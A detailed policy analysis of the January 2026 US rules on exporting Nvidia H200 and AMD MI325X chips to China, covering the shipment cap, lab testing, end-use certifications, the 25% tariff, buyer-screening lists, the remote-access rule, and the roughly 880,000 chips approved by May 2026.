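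Suppose Nvidia applies to send 75,000 H200s to China and has not exported any there before. It must already have shipped at least 150,000 to American customers:

- Exports: 75,000 × 15,832 = about 1.19 billion TPP
- Minimum US shipments: 150,000 × 15,832 = about 2.37 billion TPP

The count of US shipments starts when the chip first went on sale in the US and stops on the date of the application. Exports to China are also cumulative. If Nvidia had already sent 75,000 H200s to other Chinese buyers, a second batch of 75,000 would bring the total to 150,000, and Nvidia would need 300,000 US shipments.

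A licensing officer who reviews pending applications one at a time could miss that together they exceed the cap. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, so its cap is 100,000, and it files two applications for 75,000 each. Either would comply on its own, but together they exceed the cap by 50,000. The word "aggregate" in the rule suggests that BIS must add them up.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters requested sales of 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. By the same arithmetic, exporters would need roughly 1.76 million chips in American hands to ship everything BIS approved, and would have needed 6.8 million to ship everything they requested. These totals combine Nvidia and AMD chips, and each model has its own cap, so they can't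 be used to tell whether either company complied. The cap also applies only to chips that are actually exported.

This is probably the easiest condition to enforce, because BIS can compare Nvidia's sales records with customs data. It is less clear that the cap achieves its purpose. Since the US total includes every sale since launch, an exporter could send China a very large number of chips in a few months without exceeding the cap. But American companies also have Blackwell chips, so China could receive half as many H200s as they do and still gain much less than half as much new computing power.

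Because the cap limits a chip's sales in China to half its American sales, it also rules out chips designed only for China. Nvidia could not use this policy to sell a new China-only chip that was a third faster than the H200, even though the performance limits would allow it.

### Independent testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The lab can choose a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip. It must check TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips and the amount of memory in the package.

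The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and cannot be under Chinese control. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time for any reason. An exporter that used the lab then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a qualified replacement. The rule has no system for approving labs in advance, so BIS must judge a lab's independence and expertise after the exporter has picked it.

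Lab testing should catch an exporter that mislabels a B200 as an H200 or ships an H200 with altered specifications. The testing requirement is the only condition with a built-in check by someone other than the government or a party to the sale. But Nvidia would risk a great deal by mislabelling a mass-produced chip, and critics are much more concerned about who will use genuine H200s, which the lab does not examine.

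The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release said the tests verify the product's "performance and security". The rule's instructions to the lab cover technical capabilities and functions, but every measurement they list concerns performance. A lab could follow them without checking for security flaws or features that might help locate the chip later.

### The ban on military use

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be subject to certain weapons-related sanctions or be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. This condition does not include the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. Banned parties may not use the chips remotely either.

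Much of this repeats definitions and restrictions that BIS already had, so it adds less than the cap or the testing. The confirmation makes the exporter answerable for a specific claim, but that claim is still hard to verify. The same H200 can train a shopping assistant or analyse satellite images, and a visitor to the data centre would see no difference.

Witnesses raised this problem at a House hearing on 13 January. According to Citizen Portal's *House Foreign Affairs hearing* (2026), an AI-generated summary, former deputy national security adviser Jon Finer warned that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes the line between civilian and military users hard to enforce. Matt Pottinger, who held a similar post in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

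Commerce could best defend the condition by pointing out that the exporter must also disclose who will use the chips remotely and how the buyer will screen those users. The strength of that defence depends on the quality of the disclosures.

### Remote access and the buyer's customers

Many of the largest potential buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, a business known as "infrastructure as a service". A customer can train a model on the chips from another city or country with only data crossing a border, so knowing where the chips are is not enough to know who is using them.

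The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures and send it to BIS. The buyer uses these procedures to check its customers' identities and backgrounds, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. BIS's introduction calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the certification sets no minimum standard. For example, it does not specify what documents a cloud company must collect, whether it must identify a customer's owners, or how often it must repeat the checks. Reviewers judge applications case by case and can reject a poor description, so the requirement's strength depends heavily on how critically they read it.

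The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This list could be very informative for a small data centre with three customers, but a large Chinese cloud company may have a huge number of customers that change daily, so its list will soon be out of date. The certification does not require the exporter to update the list, although BIS could add that as a licence condition.

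If the buyer is a cloud provider, the exporter must verify two further restrictions. The provider may not transfer the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of any model trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop the provider from releasing such a model for public download. The provider also may not give a banned party direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. If it trained a public chatbot on H200s, it would have to keep the Chinese military from using it, including soldiers who could open accounts under other people's names.

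These restrictions go further than a ban on selling chips to the military, which supports Commerce's description of the rule, but they are also much harder to enforce. They appear to leave a gap because they apply only if the buyer or end user provides infrastructure as a service. A company that trained a model only for itself and then published the weights might not be covered.

The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site. Good locks and access records would make theft harder, but a buyer that wanted to move the chips could ignore its own rules. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that transfers within China are still subject to a presumption of denial, so a licensed buyer cannot legally resell its H200s to another company there without new permission.

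The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, also requires exporters and data centres to investigate whether customers have Chinese owners or controllers. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement applies when a data centre or a group of linked ones exceeds 12 million TPP. That equals 758 H200s. Under the January rule, by contrast, banned military users may not use even one licensed chip.

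### How the 25% charge works

President Trump imposed the 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House proclamation argues that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, and never mentions China or exports. It imposes the duty on a narrow group of foreign chips from 15 January 2026, the day BIS's rule took effect.

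The group consists of chips in two performance ranges:

| Range | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s | H200 |
| Upper | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s | MI325X |

Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* noted that the accompanying fact sheet names both chips. Imports for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector are exempt from the duty, so it falls mainly on chips that will leave the country again. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* described it as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States".

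The proclamation rules out drawback, a refund that often lets companies reclaim most of the duty on goods they import and then export. BIS's testing requirement also appears to prevent exporters from avoiding the tariff by testing chips in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can hold goods without paying duty, and then sending them on to China. The tests must take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, which for tariff purposes generally excludes such zones.

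The duty applies to the chip's customs value, so it may differ from 25% of the price in the sale to China. If a chip has a customs value of $20,000 and Nvidia sells it for $25,000, the duty is $5,000, or 20% of the sale price. On 75,000 such chips, the duty would total $375 million.

The tariff does not cover every chip that BIS will consider for China. Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but a lower memory bandwidth, about 3,350 GB/s. The H100 meets the performance conditions for case-by-case review and falls outside both tariff ranges, so Nvidia could apparently export it without paying this duty.

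Members of Congress asked at the January hearing whether the fee would reduce the security risks, according to Citizen Portal. It would probably do so only by discouraging some sales through higher prices, since the rate is the same for harmless and dangerous buyers. The fee also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, though the money goes to the Treasury, not to the officials who review the applications.

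### Legal doubts about charging for exports

The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for goods in export transit. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it barred a harbour tax on exports because the tax depended on the value of the cargo and was not a fair charge for using the harbour.

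A direct 25% charge on H200 sales to China would therefore raise serious legal problems. The 2018 Act's ban on application fees would also be an obstacle if the government made payment a condition of the licence. A tariff formally avoids both problems, since Nvidia owes the money when the chips enter the United States, before any export.

A challenger could argue that this tariff is a disguised export tax. The government requires the chips to enter the United States to qualify for export, exempts nearly all domestic uses, and refuses the usual refund when the chips leave. Section 232 also requires a finding that the imports threaten national security, and the challenger could question how chips that stay only long enough for a laboratory test do so.

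The government would argue that the duty applies on entry whether or not the chip is ever exported, and that importers have no constitutional right to a refund. It could also cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), where the Supreme Court allowed the president to impose fees on imported oil under Section 232. That case supports the president's power over imports, but it did not involve goods that the government had required to pass through the country on their way elsewhere.

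The challenge has some merit, though a court might well defer to the president on national security. A court may never rule on it, because Nvidia and AMD, the companies with the clearest right to sue, need the government's permission to sell the chips.

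## Which Chinese buyers the rules exclude and which they leave to judgement

BIS has not published a list of Chinese companies that may buy H200-class chips, either in the January 2026 rule or elsewhere. The contents of licence applications are generally confidential under the 2018 Act. The "approved buyers" in press reports are companies that BIS has named in individual licences, and those licences don't entitle them to further purchases.

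The public rules mostly describe unacceptable buyers. A reviewer can check a proposed buyer in four ways:

| Check | Who decides | Effect on an H200 application for a user in China |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Presumption of denial |
| Military end-user definitions | The exporter first, then the reviewing departments | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese military companies list | The Department of Defense | None automatically |
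| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Nobody; it depends on the facts | None, because a user in China needs a licence anyway |

Even the two strictest checks stop short of a ban, since officials can lawfully approve a sale despite a presumption of denial.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on it since 2019. Each entry sets out which goods need a licence and how officials will review applications. For most Chinese companies on the list, everything under BIS's jurisdiction needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

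The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies go on the Entity List. They need "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company is involved in harmful activities or is likely to be. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Defense alone can therefore keep a company on the list, but it cannot by itself stop a chip sale to an unlisted company.

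The January rule applies the list to everyone involved in a sale, including remote users, so a cloud company with a clean record could fail this check because of one customer.

Anyone can look up a name on the list in a few minutes, so this check is the easiest to audit. But the list includes only parties that officials have already investigated, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary much faster than a committee can add it to the list.

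### Military end users

BIS's regulations define a "military end user" as a country's armed services, national guard, national police or government intelligence organisations. The term also covers any entity whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, such as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military equipment. The regulations define military intelligence separately.

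BIS wrote the definition for a separate control on less sensitive goods, and the January rule applies it to H200-class chips. BIS also publishes a list of some military end users, but an unlisted company can still be one, so the exporter must investigate what the buyer does as well as check the list. Choosing not to investigate doesn't protect the exporter, because BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

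The definition of a military end user is clear for a missile factory and much less clear for a company with a few military customers. A software firm that sells the same accounting program to 10,000 businesses, including a naval shipyard, helps the shipyard operate, but calling the firm a military end user would be hard to justify. If the firm adapted its software to design warships, the case for calling it one would be strong. Most large Chinese technology companies probably fall between these examples, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same buyer.

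### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. To be listed, a company must also do business in the United States, directly or indirectly (Department of Defense, 2026).

The latest version of the 1260H list came out on 8 June 2026. It added 65 names, including the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon removed ten entities because they did not operate in the United States, which is not evidence that their military ties had ended.

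The name of the list suggests closer military ties than the legal test requires. The Associated Press story *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the list now has 188 entities and that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because of their affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The law treats companies affiliated with that ministry as potential contributors to China's defence industry, and the Pentagon does not have to show that they sold anything to the armed forces.

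The list mainly affects Pentagon contracts. Since 30 June 2026, the department has generally been unable to buy directly from listed companies or companies they control, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that Section 1260H itself imposed no immediate consequences, but warned that anyone dealing with a listed company may be subject to the military end-user rules and that the company is more likely to face US investment restrictions.

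A company on the Pentagon's list can still receive H200s, because the January rule does not mention Section 1260H. A licensing officer could agree that the Pentagon was right to list a company for its ties to the ministry, and still conclude that the company does not intend to support military end uses. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that Commerce had cleared sales to companies on the list, including Tencent, which had been listed since 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

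The listing should still matter to reviewers, and Defense can cite the evidence behind it when it recommends denial. If Defense did not object to a buyer it had listed, an auditor should find out why. The reason may be poor coordination, since different parts of the department list companies and review licences. The office responsible for acquisition issued the notice of the list, while the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews export licences, belongs to the policy office.

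### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

Under the headquarters test, a Singapore firm whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as Chinese. Nearly all Chinese buyers have their headquarters in China, so the test can't separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. It matters when the chips go to other countries. H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in Japan need a licence, and the application faces a presumption of denial, whereas a Japanese company would not need a licence to equip a data centre there for its own use.

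As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Tokyo, even though US officials could probably inspect them more easily in Tokyo. This difference is hard to defend as a judgement about which location is safer. The cap on sales, the laboratory tests and the 25% tariff were all designed for chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which might justify the difference, but none of these measures would prevent misuse by the buyer.

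### Companies that listed parties half-own

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to stop listed companies from buying through affiliates. It extended the restrictions on parties named on the Entity List, the military end-user list and certain sanctions lists to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. If one company on the Entity List owned 30% of a firm and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the firm because their combined stake was 55%.

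The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again.

The extension appears to have been driven more by diplomacy than by any new finding about affiliates. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the truce between the two governments. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the decision carried out the consensus from the latest round of trade talks.

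During the suspension, a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically subject to the parent's restrictions. BIS treats such ownership as a warning sign, and reviewers can refuse a licence because of it. The exporter can still truthfully certify that the subsidiary itself is not on the list, though the same certification would be false once the rule returns.

The date matters for applications already pending. If BIS registered an application on 1 December 2026 and the departments used all 90 days, the decision would come on 1 March 2027. A buyer eligible for case-by-case review at the start could lose that eligibility by the end. An auditor should check ownership both on the day of the application and on the day BIS issued the licence.

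The rule would have required exporters to trace the owners of every customer through Chinese company records that are often incomplete. That burden is a reasonable objection to applying the rule to tens of thousands of routine exports. The objection is much weaker for a few large sales of AI chips, because a thorough review should establish who owns the buyer anyway.

### Overseas units and the May 2026 guidance

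For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether Chinese companies' overseas units still needed licences at all. The confusion arose in four steps:

1. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.
2. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and moved the requirement for the most powerful ones into it.
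3. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.
4. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, since it was now part of a system that BIS was not enforcing.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), stating that the requirement had applied throughout because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), described the guidance as a direct response to industry confusion.

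Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials disagreed internally about whether the policy had accidentally created a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS has the better legal argument, since it promised only not to enforce new requirements. But it let the doubt persist for a year, and a company that bought chips in that period could plausibly say it acted in good faith. If a Chinese company now applies for H200s, reviewers should ask what its overseas units bought between May 2025 and May 2026, and whether they had licences. The answers would show how carefully the company follows export rules and how much computing power it already has.

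### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company could also avoid the licence requirement by renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. American controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to customers who could not have bought them, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

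The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials review these applications case by case.

The threshold is low compared with the clusters that train the largest models, which contain tens of thousands of chips, but it allows smaller projects. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so a data centre could rent out 333 of them to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit, although the United States does not let those customers buy any. A customer might try to rent 333 in each of ten data centres. To prevent some of this, BIS counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as a unified whole. Ten unrelated data centres would probably not count as linked,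 but it would be hard to train one model efficiently across them.

The rule also applies to later changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount, even if it took no part in the original export. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", so a Chinese buyer licensed to use H200s internally would seem to need new permission to rent out 758 of them.

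BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose the products or posts each person sees. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. The operator would have to monitor what its customer was running or trust the customer's description.

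Existing services must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". The interagency review can itself take 90 days, not counting some delays, so an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could still miss the deadline. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. In those five countries, a local data centre needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers.

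After these changes, the treatment of a Chinese company that wants H200s depends heavily on where the chips are and who owns them:

| How the company gets access | Licence and review standard |
|---|---|
| Buys chips for China, shipped from the United States | Licence needed; case by case, with the nine certifications |
| Buys chips for its own data centre in Japan | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
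| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a Japanese company in Japan | Licence needed for the data centre's chips; case by case |
| Rents less than that from the same company | No licence needed under the November rule |

### Four possible tests for an acceptable buyer

Under the current rules, officials judge case by case whether to license sales to any buyer in China that is neither on the Entity List nor a military end user. Critics of the H200 sales often apply a stricter test, so they may consider an approval a mistake even when it complies with the rules.

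The strictest rule would exclude every Chinese buyer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 policy statement: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) described his concern that advanced American chips could speed up China's AI development.

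If that is the danger, who buys the chips matters much less. A harmless company that trains a powerful model adds to China's abilities, and the government may later use the model or hire the people who built it. Sales to civilian companies could also free Chinese-made chips for the armed forces. Suppose China can make 500,000 accelerators a year and its civilian companies want all of them. If those companies import 200,000 from Nvidia, the military can take 200,000 domestic chips without leaving them short. Checking the importers would not reveal this, because none of them would have broken a rule.

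A complete ban would also be the easiest rule to apply, because reviewers would not have to investigate a Chinese company's customers or trust its promises. They would still have to deal with smuggling and foreign front companies.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, makes the main argument against a ban. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in China, which it could use to grow, improve its technology and spread its standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

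The argument is strongest over the long term. Sales within China would pay for Huawei's next generation of chips, and Chinese programmers would write their software for those chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei could then sell the chips and software together abroad. If that happened, the United States would have delayed China for a few years but lost the revenue and influence it gets from supplying the technology.

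However, China's government already protects Huawei's market to some extent. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had stopped it selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its fiscal year. American licences can't keep Nvidia in a market that Beijing wants to close. Huang could reply that the earlier American restrictions encouraged Beijing to close it, and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October shows that Chinese companies still want the chips when they can get them.

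The disagreement depends largely on how soon Huawei can make enough good chips. Amodei's argument is stronger if Huawei will be short of them for years, because each H200 would then add computing power that China would otherwise lack. But if Huawei could soon supply the whole market, refusing sales would achieve little, which would strengthen Huang's argument. Both men also have commercial interests, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

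A second possible test would exclude companies on the Pentagon's list. The best argument for it is consistency. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, called the June designations a warning to American businesses and "all levels of government". It is awkward for one department to issue that warning while another licenses powerful chips to the same companies. The test would also be simple to audit, because anyone could compare the names on the licences with the names on the list.

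But the Pentagon did not design the list for this purpose. It leaves out companies with no American business, however close they are to the Chinese military. It has also been unstable, as the Pentagon released and retracted the 2026 update twice before finalising it, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Nio to Chinese Military-Linked List* (2026). Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label, as Liu reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026). Excluding them would give Huawei some of China's largest customers, the outcome Huang fears, and might push sales towards smaller firms that American officials know less about.

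A published list of approved buyers would reverse this approach. BIS has a precedent in its "validated end-user" programme, which lets exporters ship certain goods to approved foreign companies without a separate licence each time. Until the end of 2025 it covered chip factories in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 BIS created a version for data centres, which required the host country's government to give assurances that the technology would be secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

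Under this approach, officials could investigate a buyer thoroughly once, before any sale was pending, so that later approvals could be fast without being careless. Approved companies must agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The departments must also approve a company unanimously, which gives Defense a veto it does not have over ordinary licences.

China's government might refuse to allow the inspections, which would leave the list empty or based on paperwork. A company's customers and owners can also change after its approval. And Chinese companies might not want to be on the list, since a public American endorsement could cause them trouble with their own government.

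The present approach, judging each application individually, is the most flexible. Reviewers can use classified intelligence that a public list could not reveal, and can consider what the buyer wants the chips for and how many it needs. Unlike a list of names, this approach could allow a company 2,000 chips for medical research but refuse it 50,000 for a public cloud service.

Outsiders can't tell a careful individual judgement from a careless one, because both produce the same licence. Individual judgement also needs time and good information, and GAO found that reviewers did not always have BIS's background reports on buyers. The government could combine the approaches by keeping individual judgement but requiring a written explanation, signed by a senior official, for any sale to a company on the Pentagon's list. Auditors could then examine the reasons given for each of these sales, though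 that would not settle whether the sales are wise.

### Three hypothetical buyers

Suppose three companies in China want H200s. None of them is on the Entity List.

- **A cloud company** wants 40,000 chips to rent to thousands of business customers. It is on the Pentagon's list because of its ties to the industry ministry.
- **A carmaker** wants 2,000 chips to train driver-assistance software. It is not on the Pentagon's list, but a subsidiary builds armoured trucks for the Chinese army.
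- **A new reseller**, founded four months ago, wants 5,000 chips for customers it has yet to find. It is not on the Pentagon's list either. Two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 25% of it.

| Test | Cloud company | Carmaker | New reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese buyer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No company on the Pentagon's list | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Published approved list | Possible, with inspections | Possible, if separate from the truck business | Refuse |
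| Individual judgement | Depends on its customers | Depends on the subsidiary | Refuse |

The Pentagon's list gives the worst result here because it stops a well-known company but lets through a reseller with obvious warning signs. Its supporters could fairly reply that they would use it alongside individual review, which would catch the reseller. But the example shows that absence from the list is poor evidence that a buyer is safe.

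The cloud company is eligible for case-by-case review despite its listing. Its order of 40,000 chips totals about 633 million TPP, more than 50 times the threshold for rented computing. Reviewers would need to know who its largest customers are, how it identifies new ones, and whether any customers work for the armed forces. They could approve a smaller number of chips for the company's own use and refuse the rest. If they approved the full order based on a two-page description of its customer checks, they would have followed the procedure but learned little about who would use the chips.

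The carmaker looks safer, but its subsidiary is a serious problem. Building armoured trucks is military production, so the subsidiary is almost certainly a military end user, and the exporter must confirm that the subsidiary will have no access to the chips. That confirmation would be hard to believe if the two businesses share engineers and a data centre. If they are separate, the carmaker has an advantage over the cloud company, because it has one main use for the chips, so an inspector could more easily notice any other use. The Pentagon, which listed BYD and NIO in June, might also list the carmaker after BIS approved the sale, but the licence would remain valid unless BIS revoked it.

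The reseller is not itself on the Entity List. Two firms that are on the list own a combined 55% of it, but this does not automatically disqualify it while the ownership rule is suspended. However, the reseller can't name the companies that will use the chips, so the exporter cannot confirm that none of them is a military end user. Each resale within China would also need new permission, under a presumption of denial. BIS should refuse the application or return it until the reseller has named its customers. Even then, reviewers would have to explain why a company owned mostly by two listed firms should receive chips that neither firm could buy.

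## The Chinese companies approved by May 2026

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to buyers in China, according to an internal BIS summary of that date. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the summary on 19 November under a provision of the 2018 Act.

The largest approvals went to China's biggest internet companies, including Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies for more than a year. Exporters had asked for far more chips than BIS approved, and several of the largest approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. Officials seem to have limited how many chips companies could buy more strictly than which companies could buy them.

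### What a 26% approval rate means

Exporters applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS approved about 26% of those chips, across 21 applications averaging about 41,900 chips each.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes two men who drew opposite conclusions from these figures. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said officials had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

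The 26% is weak evidence for Rasgon's view because it is a share of chips, not of buyers. Suppose five companies each ask for 300,000 chips and BIS allows each of them 75,000. The approval rate is 25%, even though BIS has refused none of the companies and may not have examined any of them closely. To judge how carefully officials chose the buyers, an auditor would need to know how many companies they turned away, and why.

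The total requested may also count some orders twice. When BIS returns an application without action, the exporter can file a new one for a smaller quantity. If an exporter applied for 400,000 chips, got the application back, then applied for 75,000 and won approval, its requests would add up to 475,000. The approval rate would be 16%, even though BIS approved the full quantity in the only application it decided.

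BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips, since it may have reduced some requests, returned others and still been considering the rest on 11 May. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, so the committee may be able to tell these outcomes apart.

The committee highlighted Nvidia's application of 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about half the number of chips BIS later approved for all buyers together. BIS eventually approved 150,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD combined for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

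Nvidia filed that request 11 days after President Trump announced the new policy and 27 days before BIS published the rule, so it could not have known exactly what it would have to certify. Under the cap in the January rule, Nvidia would have needed to ship 890,000 H200s to American customers before exporting the number it had requested for Tencent. An auditor should find out whether BIS judged these early applications by the new rule, and when BIS received the certifications.

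### The largest approvals

Five corporate groups account for nearly half of the approved chips.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17.0% | Not listed |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
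| All other buyers | 457,868 | 52.0% | |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% | |

ByteDance owns TikTok, and Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat. Each was approved for 150,000 chips in total under two licences, one for Nvidia chips and one for AMD chips, which went to separate units of the group.

These are large quantities for the AI industry. The American company xAI opened a computing cluster in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same processing performance as H200s. A buyer with 75,000 H200s would have three-quarters of that cluster's processing power. Together, the 879,868 chips have at least as much processing power as 387,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

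### Whether 75,000 was a limit, and on what

The January rule does not limit how many chips one buyer may receive, but the news agency Reuters reported in May that the licences set such a limit. Other outlets described the limit differently. Quartz (2026) wrote that it applied to each approved company, while TrendForce, a market research firm, wrote that it applied to each customer. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described it as a limit on each licence. All three relied on the same Reuters report, so the differences probably come from paraphrasing.

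The approvals for Tencent and ByteDance rule out the interpretation that each corporate group could have only 75,000 chips in total. Three other interpretations remain possible, and they differ greatly in how much they would restrict a large company.

| If the limit of 75,000 applied to | Could Tencent get 150,000? | How could a group get more? |
|---|---|---|
| Each corporate group | No | It could not |
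| Each licence | Yes | By having the exporter apply again |
| Each buying unit | Yes | By buying through another subsidiary |
| Each exporter's sales to a group | Yes | By finding a third exporter |

A limit on each licence would hardly restrict anyone, and a limit on each buying unit would be almost as easy to avoid, because a large Chinese company has many subsidiaries and can create more. Only a limit on each exporter's sales to a corporate group would restrict purchases much. Nvidia and AMD are the only two exporters in the data, so a group could then get no more than 150,000 chips.

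The separate units are mild evidence for a limit on each unit, since under the other two interpretations the same unit could have bought from both exporters. But Tencent and ByteDance may run Nvidia and AMD chips in data centres that belong to different subsidiaries. The limit can't be on each unit if one unit has 75,000 chips from each exporter, and it can't be on each exporter's sales if a group has more than 75,000 from Nvidia alone.

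A later report, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), described the American allowance in August as up to 100,000 chips for each company. BIS may have granted larger licences after May, or the figure may be wrong.

Whatever the 75,000-chip figure applied to, it does not seem to be based on a study of each buyer's needs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have different businesses and are unlikely to need exactly the same number of chips from a supplier. The figure is also the same for both products, even though AMD's MI325X has about 31% more processing performance than the H200.

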